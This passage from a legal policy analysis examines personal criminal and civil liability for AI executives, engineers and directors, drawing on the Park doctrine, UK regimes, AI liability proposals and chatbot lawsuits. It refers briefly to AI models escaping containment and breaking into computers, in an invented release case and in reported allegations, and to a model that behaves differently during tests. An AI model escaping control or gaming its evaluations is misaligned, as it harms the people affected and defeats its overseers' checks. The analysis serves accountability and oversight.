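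The developer offence in the Hawley-Murphy bill falls between these cases. It currently looks more like the sugar case, because there is almost no case law on what safeguards are reasonable for an AI agent. But companies already publish safety frameworks, and outside evaluators publish detailed reports on failures. As these accumulate, developers will find it harder to argue that they didn't know what the law required. Congress could speed this up by telling an agency to write minimum standards for containing agents, with a defence for companies and employees who follow them. The British government published guidance on reasonable procedures before its fraud offence took effect, and Slabe's proposal could include the same step.

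*Johnson v. United States* (2015) also helps the bill. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk" of injury, mainly because judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and estimate its risk. The Court did not doubt laws under which a jury applies a standard such as "substantial risk" to what the defendant actually did. A jury in a case under the Hawley-Murphy bill would assess actual safeguards and a break-in that had happened.

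The superintelligence ban is harder to defend. An engineer needs to know before a training run whether it is legal, but a model's abilities become clear only during training or afterwards. The September definition's clause on easy modification is worse, because she would also have to predict how other people might modify the model later. Early versions of SB 1047 had a similar problem.

Requiring proof of knowledge would reduce the unfairness. The Supreme Court has recognized that a mental element can make a law less vague in practice, since people who do not know that their conduct is covered are not guilty. But the requirement would not clarify for a jury what the law covers. If two experts testified that a model exceeds human performance in most domains and two testified that it does not, it would be very difficult to prove that the defendant knew it did.

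Rules from the new department could fix most of this. The department could publish a fixed set of tests and make it illegal to continue training a model once it scores above a given limit. Developers already test models during training, so an engineer would know when to stop. Someone could still build a dangerous model that scored below the limit, perhaps deliberately, and the department would have to keep updating the tests. The law would then cover fewer dangerous systems than the sponsors want, but anyone imprisoned under it would have had a fair chance to obey it.

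## Holding senior managers liable because of their position

If the chief executive in the release case heard only that the safety team had "some open questions", a charge of recklessness might well fail. Under some laws, his ignorance would not matter, because they hold managers liable for risks they had authority over, even if they never learned that anything was wrong. A trial under one of these laws is mostly about the manager's job and what someone in that job could have done, rather than the defendant's state of mind, which is the issue in a recklessness trial.

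### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

The American version began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers, put its own label on them and shipped them across state lines. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Dotterweich, over two shipments of mislabelled drugs and one of an adulterated drug. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody claimed he had known about the shipments. An appeals court threw out the conviction because it thought only the company could commit the crime, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four.

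Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not require awareness of wrongdoing, and that a company can act only through people. He wrote that Congress had preferred to put the risk of a bad drug on those who could at least find out about the danger, rather than on a public that was "wholly helpless". He declined to list which employees the rule covers and left that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries. Dotterweich's sentence was a $500 fine on each count and 60 days of probation.

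Thirty-two years later the Court applied the rule to the president of a much larger company, Acme Markets, which had about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to the president, John Park, about signs of rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors found the same problem in Baltimore. Park spoke to the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the vice-president in Baltimore was dealing with it. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but rodents were still contaminating food. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, and the jury convicted him on all five counts.

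In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction and stated the rule more exactly. Once there has been a violation, the prosecution must prove that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. Park said he had relied on dependable subordinates. But the Philadelphia letter had warned him that his system was not working, and largely the same people ran sanitation in both cities.

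The law does not require the impossible, so a manager can argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. He has to produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. The defence is narrow. The Court was willing to suppose that no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, but said this did not mean he was unable to keep 16 warehouses clean. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), birds kept getting into a food warehouse in Hawaii, and the company was waiting to put up a large wire cage when inspectors came. An appeals court upheld the president's conviction because nothing suggested that he could not have thought of a cage sooner.

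Park's fine was $50 a count, or $250 in all, though the Act allowed up to a year in prison. Justice Potter Stewart dissented because he thought the trial judge had in effect told jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty. Stewart agreed with the majority's rule, which he read as a negligence standard. It is still unclear whether he read it correctly, and the answer matters much more when the sentence is prison.

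Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Some salmonella tests of the hens and barns came back positive in 2006, and positive results became more frequent over the next four years. Before July 2010 the company tested its eggs only once, in April 2009, and found no salmonella. The government estimated that a 2010 outbreak, which officials traced to the company, made about 56,000 Americans ill. FDA inspectors found live rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. Father and son pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, and prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the judge fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced each to three months in prison followed by a year of supervised release.

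In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld, by two votes to one, the prison sentences of two executives, the DeCosters, over a salmonella outbreak. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that they were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for their employees' acts, and that the record showed negligence. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result only because of the negligence. He thought that imprisoning someone for a subordinate's violation without it would raise serious constitutional problems. Judge Arlen Beam dissented because he saw "almost wholly nonculpable conduct" in a business where salmonella is an inherent difficulty.

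The ruling also suggests a limit on penalties. Murphy accepted prison without proof of a guilty mind partly because the terms were short and the crime was a misdemeanour. She contrasted this with a case in which another court had objected to a felony that carried up to two years. A statute that threatened AI executives with 20 years in prison, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would, probably could not hold them liable for their position alone.

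### Britain's rules for senior bankers

After the financial crisis of 2008, a parliamentary commission in Britain complained that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, is meant to make both excuses harder to use. A regulator must approve each person who takes a listed post, such as chief executive or head of risk, and the bank must submit a statement of what that person is responsible for managing. The bank also keeps a map of how these statements fit together, so that no important activity is left without a responsible manager.

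If something goes wrong, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority, the two regulators, can take action against a senior manager by showing that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. she was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which this happened; and
3. she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it.

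Legislation passed in 2013 would have required the manager to prove that she took reasonable steps, but in 2016 Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulators. They need to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities. They cannot imprison her, but they can censure her publicly, ban her from senior posts or fine her, and statute sets no maximum fine. FCA rules forbid the bank from paying an FCA fine for her.

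The FCA's guidance compares the manager with a competent person in the same post at the same time, without hindsight. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority applied a closely related rule to a technology failure. The British bank TSB had moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018, and the platform failed badly, disrupting service for a large share of the bank's 5.2 million customers. The regulator fined the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to supervise the supplier, and in particular had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the platform. The regulator did not have to show that he expected the failure.

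A separate British offence carries up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail, but it requires much more. The prosecution must prove that she was aware of the risk of failure and that her conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in her position. The offence punishes serious personal fault, and her position only determines whether she can commit it.

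### The Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which covers social media, search engines and some AI chatbots, exposes managers to prison, but for much narrower failures. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from a company, it can also require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure a proper answer. If the company commits an offence, such as knowingly or recklessly giving false information, and the named manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it, she is guilty too. The maximum sentence is two years.

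When a company fails to protect children in certain ways, Ofcom first decides that it has broken its duties under the Act and orders it to take specified steps. The company commits a crime only if it then disobeys without a reasonable excuse. An officer who consented to the disobedience, connived at it or allowed it through neglect is also guilty, again with a maximum sentence of two years.

### Proposals to carry the idea over to AI

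In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) consider whom the law could punish when an AI does something that would be a crime if a human did it, but no human is at fault. They imagine a shopping program for Harvard students that unforeseeably learns to buy radioactive material online, with fatal results, although its programmers took reasonable care. Convicting the program would require large changes to criminal law. They propose instead that the law designate a "Responsible Person" for each AI system in advance, through a register or a default rule. For a commercial product, the default would be the manufacturer or supplier, and the Responsible Person could be a company. If it is someone inside a company, they think it should be an executive, so that the firm cannot appoint a junior employee to take the blame.

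Abbott and Sarch doubt that a register is practical, since even simple software might cause harm and every AI system might therefore need an entry. This worry hardly applies to frontier models, which only a few companies make. The penalty is a more serious problem. Abbott and Sarch have "serious reservations" about strict criminal liability for people and would keep it as a last resort. They prefer a law that would punish a Responsible Person who negligently or recklessly breached new duties to supervise the system. But a careful Responsible Person for the shopping program would not have breached these duties, so cases like the one that prompted the proposal would often still end without a conviction.

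They also wrote that there had been no high-profile cases of AI crime without a guilty human. The break-in at Hugging Face may be such a case, unless someone at OpenAI was reckless or negligent.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that companies be strictly liable for building and running AI systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. Executives and board members would be personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, would extend liability beyond the company because, he argues, lawsuits take years and usually end in fines too small to matter to such large firms. A developer could avoid strict liability if an agency or accredited auditor approved a safety case showing that its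 system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

A model bill from Aguirre's organization, the Future of Life Institute, may be harsher on executives. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would impose strict civil liability for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. Its definition of a frontier developer includes any person who controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over developing, training, evaluating or releasing models. This seems to cover a hands-on chief executive, who could then owe damages for a catastrophe without having been careless. Passive investors and board members without such authority are exempt. The bill creates no crime and does not require the company to name a responsible officer.

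Legislators have proposed weaker measures. SB 1047 would have required a senior officer's signature. In a version of New York's RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate, a developer's safety protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". This is a small step towards a statement of responsibilities. But naming someone in a protocol does not make them liable, and the penalties in the version the legislature passed applied to developers.

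In October 2026 Giorgos Tsetis, a co-founder of the hair-supplement company Nutrafol, wrote in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026) that his legal responsibility for the safety of his products had kept him awake at night, and that this was a good thing. The responsibility made him look for risks that were not on any checklist, insist on hearing bad news early, and accept delays that cost money. He thinks it also helped the business by giving customers confidence. AI executives, he argues, stand to make billions from decisions that endanger others, while any fine falls on the company as "just another line item".

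Tsetis discloses investments in Anthropic and xAI, so his proposal would expose leaders of companies he partly owns to liability. This makes his sincerity more credible, but his evidence is still one founder's memory of a company that did well. His analogy is also weaker than it seems, because most of what he proposes for AI is closer to liability for recklessness than to the *Park* doctrine. US law regulates dietary supplements as a kind of food, so that doctrine applied to people in his position whether or not they knew of a violation. For AI, he wants consequences for leaders who release a system they know poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings, or hide problems. He does not want to punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

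### Is it just to punish someone for holding a post?

Justice Frank Murphy, who dissented in *Dotterweich*, thought that it was not. Guilt is personal, he wrote, and courts should not lightly impute it to a man with no evil intention or consciousness of wrongdoing. His objection amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. A criminal conviction condemns a person, so the state should convict only people who deserve condemnation.
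2. People deserve condemnation only for a wrong they chose to do, or for failing to take care that they could have taken.
3. A rule based on authority alone lets courts convict managers who chose no wrong and took all the care that anyone could reasonably expect.

It follows that such a rule lets the state convict people whom it should not.

Arguably, not every conviction condemns the person convicted. Few people would think much worse of a supermarket president who was fined $250 for a dirty warehouse. But this is hard to argue when prison is involved, and advocates of criminal liability for AI executives usually want convictions to condemn.

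In *Park*, the Supreme Court replied that the manager has failed to do something she ought to have done. It said the duties of the post are demanding, perhaps onerous, but "no more stringent than the public has a right to expect" of people who voluntarily take charge of businesses that affect its health. By the same reasoning, someone who chooses to run an AI company accepts the duty to prevent harm along with the power and the pay, so a failure to carry out that duty is her own.

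This reply is persuasive against a manager who neglects the duty, but much less so against one who performs it well and fails anyway. A surgeon also takes up her work voluntarily, yet few people think she should go to prison when a patient dies despite good surgery. The reply justifies holding a careful manager liable only if accepting the post means promising success, not just effort. Such a promise would make little sense in frontier AI because, as Tsetis admits, no one can guarantee that a system is safe.

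Defenders of the doctrine can also argue that careful managers are unlikely to be prosecuted in practice. Park had received an earlier warning, and the DeCosters had seen years of positive tests. But this protection depends on prosecutors' restraint, which a defendant cannot rely on. If only careless managers deserve conviction, the statute could require proof of carelessness. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit the food and drug crime to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but Congress dropped the amendment before the bill became law.

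Frankfurter argues that someone innocent will suffer when a dangerous product gets out, and that it is better for the loss to fall on a person who could have looked into the danger, even if she was not to blame. This is a good reason to make an executive pay compensation or to remove her from her post, but a poor reason to imprison her, because prison does not relieve the victims of any of their loss.

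The objection is therefore strong against prison for careful managers but fairly weak against fines and bans. It hardly affects the Senior Managers Regime, under which the regulator must prove the manager fell short of the required standard. Aguirre, Tsetis, and Abbott and Sarch seem to accept most of the objection, since all the punishments they favour for individuals require some kind of fault.

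### The release under each rule

Applying these rules to the invented release requires three more assumptions: that a *Park*-style statute makes it a misdemeanour to release a model that later breaks into other people's computers, that an AI regulator has powers like those of the British regulators, and that the company broke a binding rule against releasing a model before finding the cause of an escape.

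| Rule | Chief executive | Chief technology officer | Head of safety | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Park* doctrine | Guilty, whatever he had heard | Guilty if she had power to stop the release | Not guilty without power to block it | Not guilty |
| Senior Managers Regime | Liable, unless he had good reason to overrule the advice | Liable if she signed without reading the report | Probably not liable | Not a senior manager |
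| Online Safety Act (false information) | Guilty if he consented to the false answer or neglected to prevent it | Guilty if she was the named manager and did not take all reasonable steps | Same as the chief technology officer, if named | Not guilty if her report was honest |
| Aguirre's proposal | Liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Same | Same, if an executive | Not covered |
| Tsetis's proposal | Liable if he knew of the risk or ignored the warning | Liable if she knew and helped to release it | Not liable | Not liable |
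| Abbott and Sarch's proposal | Guilty if designated and at least negligent | Same | Same | Should not be designated |

The *Park* rule is the only one under which it makes almost no difference what the chief executive had heard. He could not plausibly claim to have been powerless, because he ordered the release and could have kept the model off the market even if no engineer knew how to contain it. For frontier AI, the defence of impossibility would protect people who lacked authority, but rarely the person who decided to release the model.

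Under the rule, the head of safety is innocent in this case mainly because they could not block the release. Giving the head of safety a veto would make a company's releases safer, but it would also make that person a possible defendant whenever a release went wrong. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a head of safety with a veto could at least point to their written advice to wait, though the regulator might ask why they didn't use the veto.

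The Online Safety Act model would apply if the regulator asked for the containment tests and the company sent back a report that left out the three escapes. The named manager would then be at risk of liability even if the hospital had never had a problem. The model would not cover the decision to release.

### What "reasonable steps" could mean without a settled standard

A reasonable-steps rule for AI would face the same lack of agreed standards as SB 1047's certificate. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared frontier AI rules up to June 2026 and found that US states and other countries still disagree on key definitions and on what the rules should cover.

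Pending bills take quite different approaches. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If a law on managers used the same test, a chief executive who had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would only need to have published those two documents to avoid liability. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, describes risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and magnitude. That is a sensible goal for a regulator, but it would be very hard to apply as a test of one manager's conduct, because neither the manager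 nor a court has a baseline for the comparison.

The lack of a rule does not necessarily protect a manager. Quality Egg had no legal duty to test its eggs until July 2010, but the courts still held the earlier failure to test against the DeCosters, because years of positive results from the barns had given them reason to suspect the eggs. Three escapes in 200 runs are a similar warning. A competent chief executive would have read the report, asked what caused the escapes, and recorded his reasons if he overruled the head of safety. A court can judge whether he did these things without deciding how safe a frontier model has to be.

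It is harder to say when he would have done enough. Suppose the team fixes a flaw and runs the test 200 more times without an escape. A model that still escaped in 1.5% of runs would have about a 5% chance of passing. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 runs without an escape. A regulator could write such a number into a rule, but no calculation can settle whether 0.1% is low enough. A model that behaves differently during tests could also pass without being safe.

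Outside review could fill part of the gap. The food and drug law at issue in *Dotterweich* protects a seller who relied in good faith on a supplier's signed guaranty that the goods were lawful, and Aguirre's approved safety cases would give developers similar protection. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed independent organizations would assess the largest developers. A manager who gave the assessors all the information she had and followed their recommendations would have good evidence that she took reasonable steps. At present she could point to little more than company frameworks and the voluntary White House commitments, which include independent audits and board oversight.

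For criminal penalties, the two-stage method in the Online Safety Act is probably the fairest available. A regulator who learned of the three escapes could order the company not to release the model until it had found the cause. The chief executive would then know exactly what the law required, and if he released the model anyway, he could not complain that the standard was vague or that he was being punished for his title. But the method works only if the regulator learns of the escapes before the release, and in the invented case only the company knew.

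## Civil lawsuits against named founders, executives and engineers

In the release case, the hospital and its patients could sue the company for damages without waiting for a prosecutor or regulator. They could also name the chief executive, the chief technology officer, the head of safety and even the evaluation engineer as defendants. Dozens of lawsuits over chatbots already name a founder or chief executive alongside the company, but none of the leading cases has yet produced a ruling on whether that person is liable.

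### When a lawsuit can reach a person

An employee who carelessly injures a stranger is liable even if she was doing her job. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, applies this rule to anyone acting on someone else's behalf. Victims usually sue only the employer, which is vicariously liable and has more money. If they also sue an individual, they must connect her to a particular wrong, as in the California case about the condominium board.

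The chief executive took part in the release decision by ordering it, but the hospital would still have to prove that the decision was negligent. The engineer is much less likely to be held liable, because she tested the model properly and reported what she found. Even if she had skipped half the runs that her manager assigned, the hospital would have to show that she owed outsiders a duty to test carefully, because under the *Restatement* breaking a duty to her employer is not enough to make her liable to them.

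Claims about defective products fit individuals less well. Strict product liability falls on businesses that make or sell a product, and engineers normally do neither on their own account. It is also unclear whether an AI model is a product, though a negligence claim does not depend on this. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a product, and the most common answer was that it is not, unless it is part of a physical object.

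The court also needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. People can be sued over almost anything in their home state, but elsewhere jurisdiction depends on their own connection with the state. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the actress Shirley Jones sued a writer and an editor in California over an article they had produced in Florida for the *National Enquirer*. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the newspaper's activities in California did not count as the writer's or editor's own, but it let the case proceed because the two had aimed their work at a Californian. An engineer who helps build a chatbot for worldwide use has not obviously aimed that work at Florida or Texas.

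Individuals can be removed from a case that continues against their companies if the court lacks jurisdiction over them. In *Order Granting Defendants Mike and Sue McCloskey's Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a federal judge in California dismissed on this ground the claims against the McCloskeys, whom consumers had sued alongside Coca-Cola and the dairy company Fairlife. Such a ruling does not decide whether the person did anything wrong, and the plaintiffs may be able to sue again in a state whose courts have jurisdiction.

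### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. That October she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as well as Google.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarizes Garcia's allegations against the founders, which focused to an unusual degree on their personal conduct. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a chatbot model as engineers at Google, which refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in November 2021 and founded their own company. Garcia alleged that they personally coded and designed much of its model and directed the staff. In August 2024 Google agreed to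 a $2.7 billion deal to license the model and rehired both men.

The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia conceded that neither Florida's statute on out-of-state defendants nor the Constitution's due process clause provided it directly. She relied instead on an exception for owners who are their company's "alter ego". To use it, she had to allege that:

1. the founders dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence;
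2. they used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose; and
3. this misuse injured her.

If she was right, the court's jurisdiction over the company would extend to them.

On May 21, 2025, the judge denied the founders' motion without prejudice, allowing them to refile it after 90 days so that Garcia could first gather evidence about jurisdiction. The complaint never used the phrase "alter ego", but the judge thought some of its allegations could conceivably support that theory, including one that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and had then left behind "a shell of a company".

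The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, described the founders as subject to the court's jurisdiction because of their personal involvement in the product. This overstates the ruling, which postponed the question. The description also confuses negligence with the alter ego test, which concerns whether the company was a sham. Personal involvement is relevant to negligence, but does not by itself make a company a sham.

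Shazeer raised the same defence in a Texas suit, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025). The parents in that case responded much as Garcia did.

No court decided the matter in Garcia's case. A January 7, 2026, filing showed that she had reached a settlement with the company, both founders and Google, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The parties did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether either founder paid anything. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment,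 which is one reason the law on individual AI developers may develop slowly. Another test could come from the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint*, which also names both founders as defendants.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. They allege that Altman bypassed safety procedures to bring forward the launch of GPT-4o, the model their son used. If they can prove this, they will have shown that Altman participated directly in the alleged wrong. Altman runs OpenAI from San Francisco, so the dispute over jurisdiction that delayed Garcia's case is unlikely to arise.

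The family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, also names "John Doe Employees 1-10" and "John Doe Investors 1-10" as defendants. California lets plaintiffs sue people they cannot yet identify under invented names and substitute the real names later. The placeholders here stand for managers, engineers and others at OpenAI who allegedly took part in the decision to cut safety testing short. If company emails obtained during the lawsuit identify an engineer as one of these people, the family could add that engineer as a named defendant.

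In February 2026 a judge coordinated the case with 11 others, a move that OpenAI and Altman supported and the Raines opposed, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The order also paused any challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December 1 the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman. OpenAI argues that product liability law does not apply because ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that they are suing over design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. There is still no reported ruling on whether Altman is personally liable.

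Other plaintiffs have also sued Altman. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a murder-suicide, but the dispute was about whether it duplicated a state court case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In September, 30 people who were present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI and Altman, as Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. Seven families had sued in April because OpenAI had not warned the police about the alleged shooter. These cases are closer to the hospital's, because the plaintiffs are suing over what someone else did after using the product.

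### California's suit names only companies

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's wider safety practices. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, not Altman or any other individual, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. He wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. The total could be far larger if the court also counted misleading statements or the people who saw them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri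 said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California courts have imposed penalties under the same statute on individuals who took part in their companies' unlawful practices, so Bonta's choice does not mean that the law protects executives. In June, Florida's attorney general sued Altman personally, along with five OpenAI entities, on grounds including negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The suit accuses OpenAI and Altman of disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

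### The directors' duty to oversee critical risks

Board members rarely design or release products themselves, but they have a duty to oversee those who do. A Delaware court set out this duty in *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had to pay roughly $250 million for making unlawful payments to doctors. The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC are both Delaware corporations, as the Florida Attorney General notes in the state's complaint.

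In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court identified two ways directors can breach their duty of oversight. They can fail to set up any system for learning about important risks, or they can set one up and then consciously ignore it. In both cases the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. A weak system or a foolish decision is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

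The hospital could not bring such a claim, because directors owe this duty to the company. The company would normally sue, but boards seldom sue their own members, so a stockholder can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. She must have owned shares at the time of the wrong, and she must either ask the board to act or show that at least half of its members could not consider the request impartially. Any money she wins goes to the company.

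Most of these suits fail before trial because the stockholder cannot show bad faith. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an exception. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety, and managers had not told it about years of worrying test results. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was the most important legal risk for a company that made only ice cream.

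A court could view containing dangerous models similarly, especially if the board in the release case had never asked for test results. But in 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against directors of the software company SolarWinds over a huge cyberattack. The board had delegated cybersecurity to committees, though it heard little from them, and the plaintiffs could not show that the directors had broken the law or acted in bad faith. Laws like SB 53 could make claims against AI companies' directors easier. If a board knowingly let the company ignore the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, a stockholder could point to a violation of law and not just a bad business risk.

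Since *In re McDonald's* (2023), corporate officers have owed a similar duty within their own areas. The head of safety in the release case would have to report serious warnings to superiors, and did so. The chief executive would be in a much worse position if he hid the warning from the board.

### Treating AI developers as professionals

Someone injured by a surgeon can sue the surgeon by name, and a court will compare the surgeon's work with that of other competent surgeons. Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, has examined whether software developers should owe a similar professional duty. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), he explains that a professional standard is useful when a service is essential, mistakes can cause severe harm, and experts cannot agree on one correct way to do the work. The standard protects a practitioner who follows any respectable approach, even if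 a jury thinks another would have been safer.

Professional status would make engineers' personal duties clearer, but it could also make engineers harder to sue. Under ordinary negligence law, a jury can find a whole industry careless. A professional standard gives much more weight to custom, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. If they all stopped investigating escapes before a release, an engineer could argue that skipping the investigation was now accepted practice.

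Choi favoured strict liability for AI in the short term, because he thought AI was not yet essential to society and so there was less reason to shelter developers from liability. Later, courts could apply the professional standard where experts still disagreed and ordinary negligence where they had reached agreement. His premise that AI was not yet essential has quickly become dated. By August 2025 OpenAI was claiming more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, according to a petition that families filed in the coordinated California cases.

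In the release case, the choice of standard would matter most for questions of judgment, such as whether 200 test runs were enough. The choice would probably not help a chief technology officer who signed without reading the report, unless respectable peers at other companies did the same.

### Who actually pays

An engineer in California who is sued over ordinary work would normally have a right to have her employer pay, so she might not lose any money even if a court ordered her to pay damages. The state's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by doing their jobs or following instructions. This applies even to unlawful instructions, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful, and employees cannot sign the protection away.

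Delaware law also lets companies indemnify directors, officers and employees when outsiders sue them. The company can pay their legal costs, settlements and damages if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving its interests, or at least not harming them. A negligent person can meet this test, and perhaps a chief executive can too if he takes a serious risk because he thinks the company must release its model before a competitor does.

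Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when the company cannot or will not indemnify a manager and reimburses the company when it does indemnify one. These policies usually exclude claims for physical injury, so the patients' claims would more likely fall under the company's general liability policy, which normally covers employees too. But since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies.

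Suppose a jury finds the chief technology officer negligent and orders her to pay $10 million to the patients. Her lawyers cost another $2 million, and she has $3 million in savings. The company indemnifies her for the full $12 million, and its insurer reimburses the company for everything above the first $1 million. The insurer therefore pays $11 million, the company pays $1 million and the officer pays nothing.

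She would be much worse off if the disaster had bankrupted the company. If her only remaining protection were an insurance policy that paid up to $6 million for damages and legal costs combined, she would owe the other $6 million and lose all her savings. Indemnification is therefore least reliable after the largest disasters, because they are the most likely to bankrupt the company.

Some costs are harder to pass on to the company or an insurer. California does not allow insurance for wilful wrongdoing or for punitive damages, which a court adds to punish especially bad conduct. The company could still indemnify punitive damages if the person had acted in good faith, but someone ordered to pay them usually has not. In derivative suits, Delaware companies can pay directors' legal costs but generally not the damages or settlement, since those are owed to the company itself. Insurance can often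 cover them. Boeing's directors settled a derivative suit over two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

### Sanctions that others cannot pay

| Sanction | Can the company pay? | Can an insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for negligence | Usually | Usually, up to the policy's limit |
| Punitive damages in California | Only if the person acted in good faith | No |
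| Settlement of a Delaware derivative suit | Generally not | Often |
| Fine from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority | No | No |
| Clawback under US stock-exchange rules | No | Only under a policy the executive buys herself |
| Ban from an industry | No | No |
| Prison | No | No |

A clawback takes back pay that an executive has already received. Under rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022, if a company listed on a US stock exchange has to correct its accounts, it must recover any bonuses its executives earned in the previous three years because of the error. This applies even if the executive did nothing wrong, and the company may not indemnify her or pay for insurance against the loss. Having to return a $4 million bonus would cost the chief technology officer more than the $10 million judgment did.

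These rules would not apply to an unsafe release itself, because it does not make the accounts wrong. Legislators could write a similar rule for safety that delayed executives' bonuses for several years and cancelled them if the company had released a model in breach of its own safety framework. But the company could still make up the loss by raising the executives' salaries afterwards.

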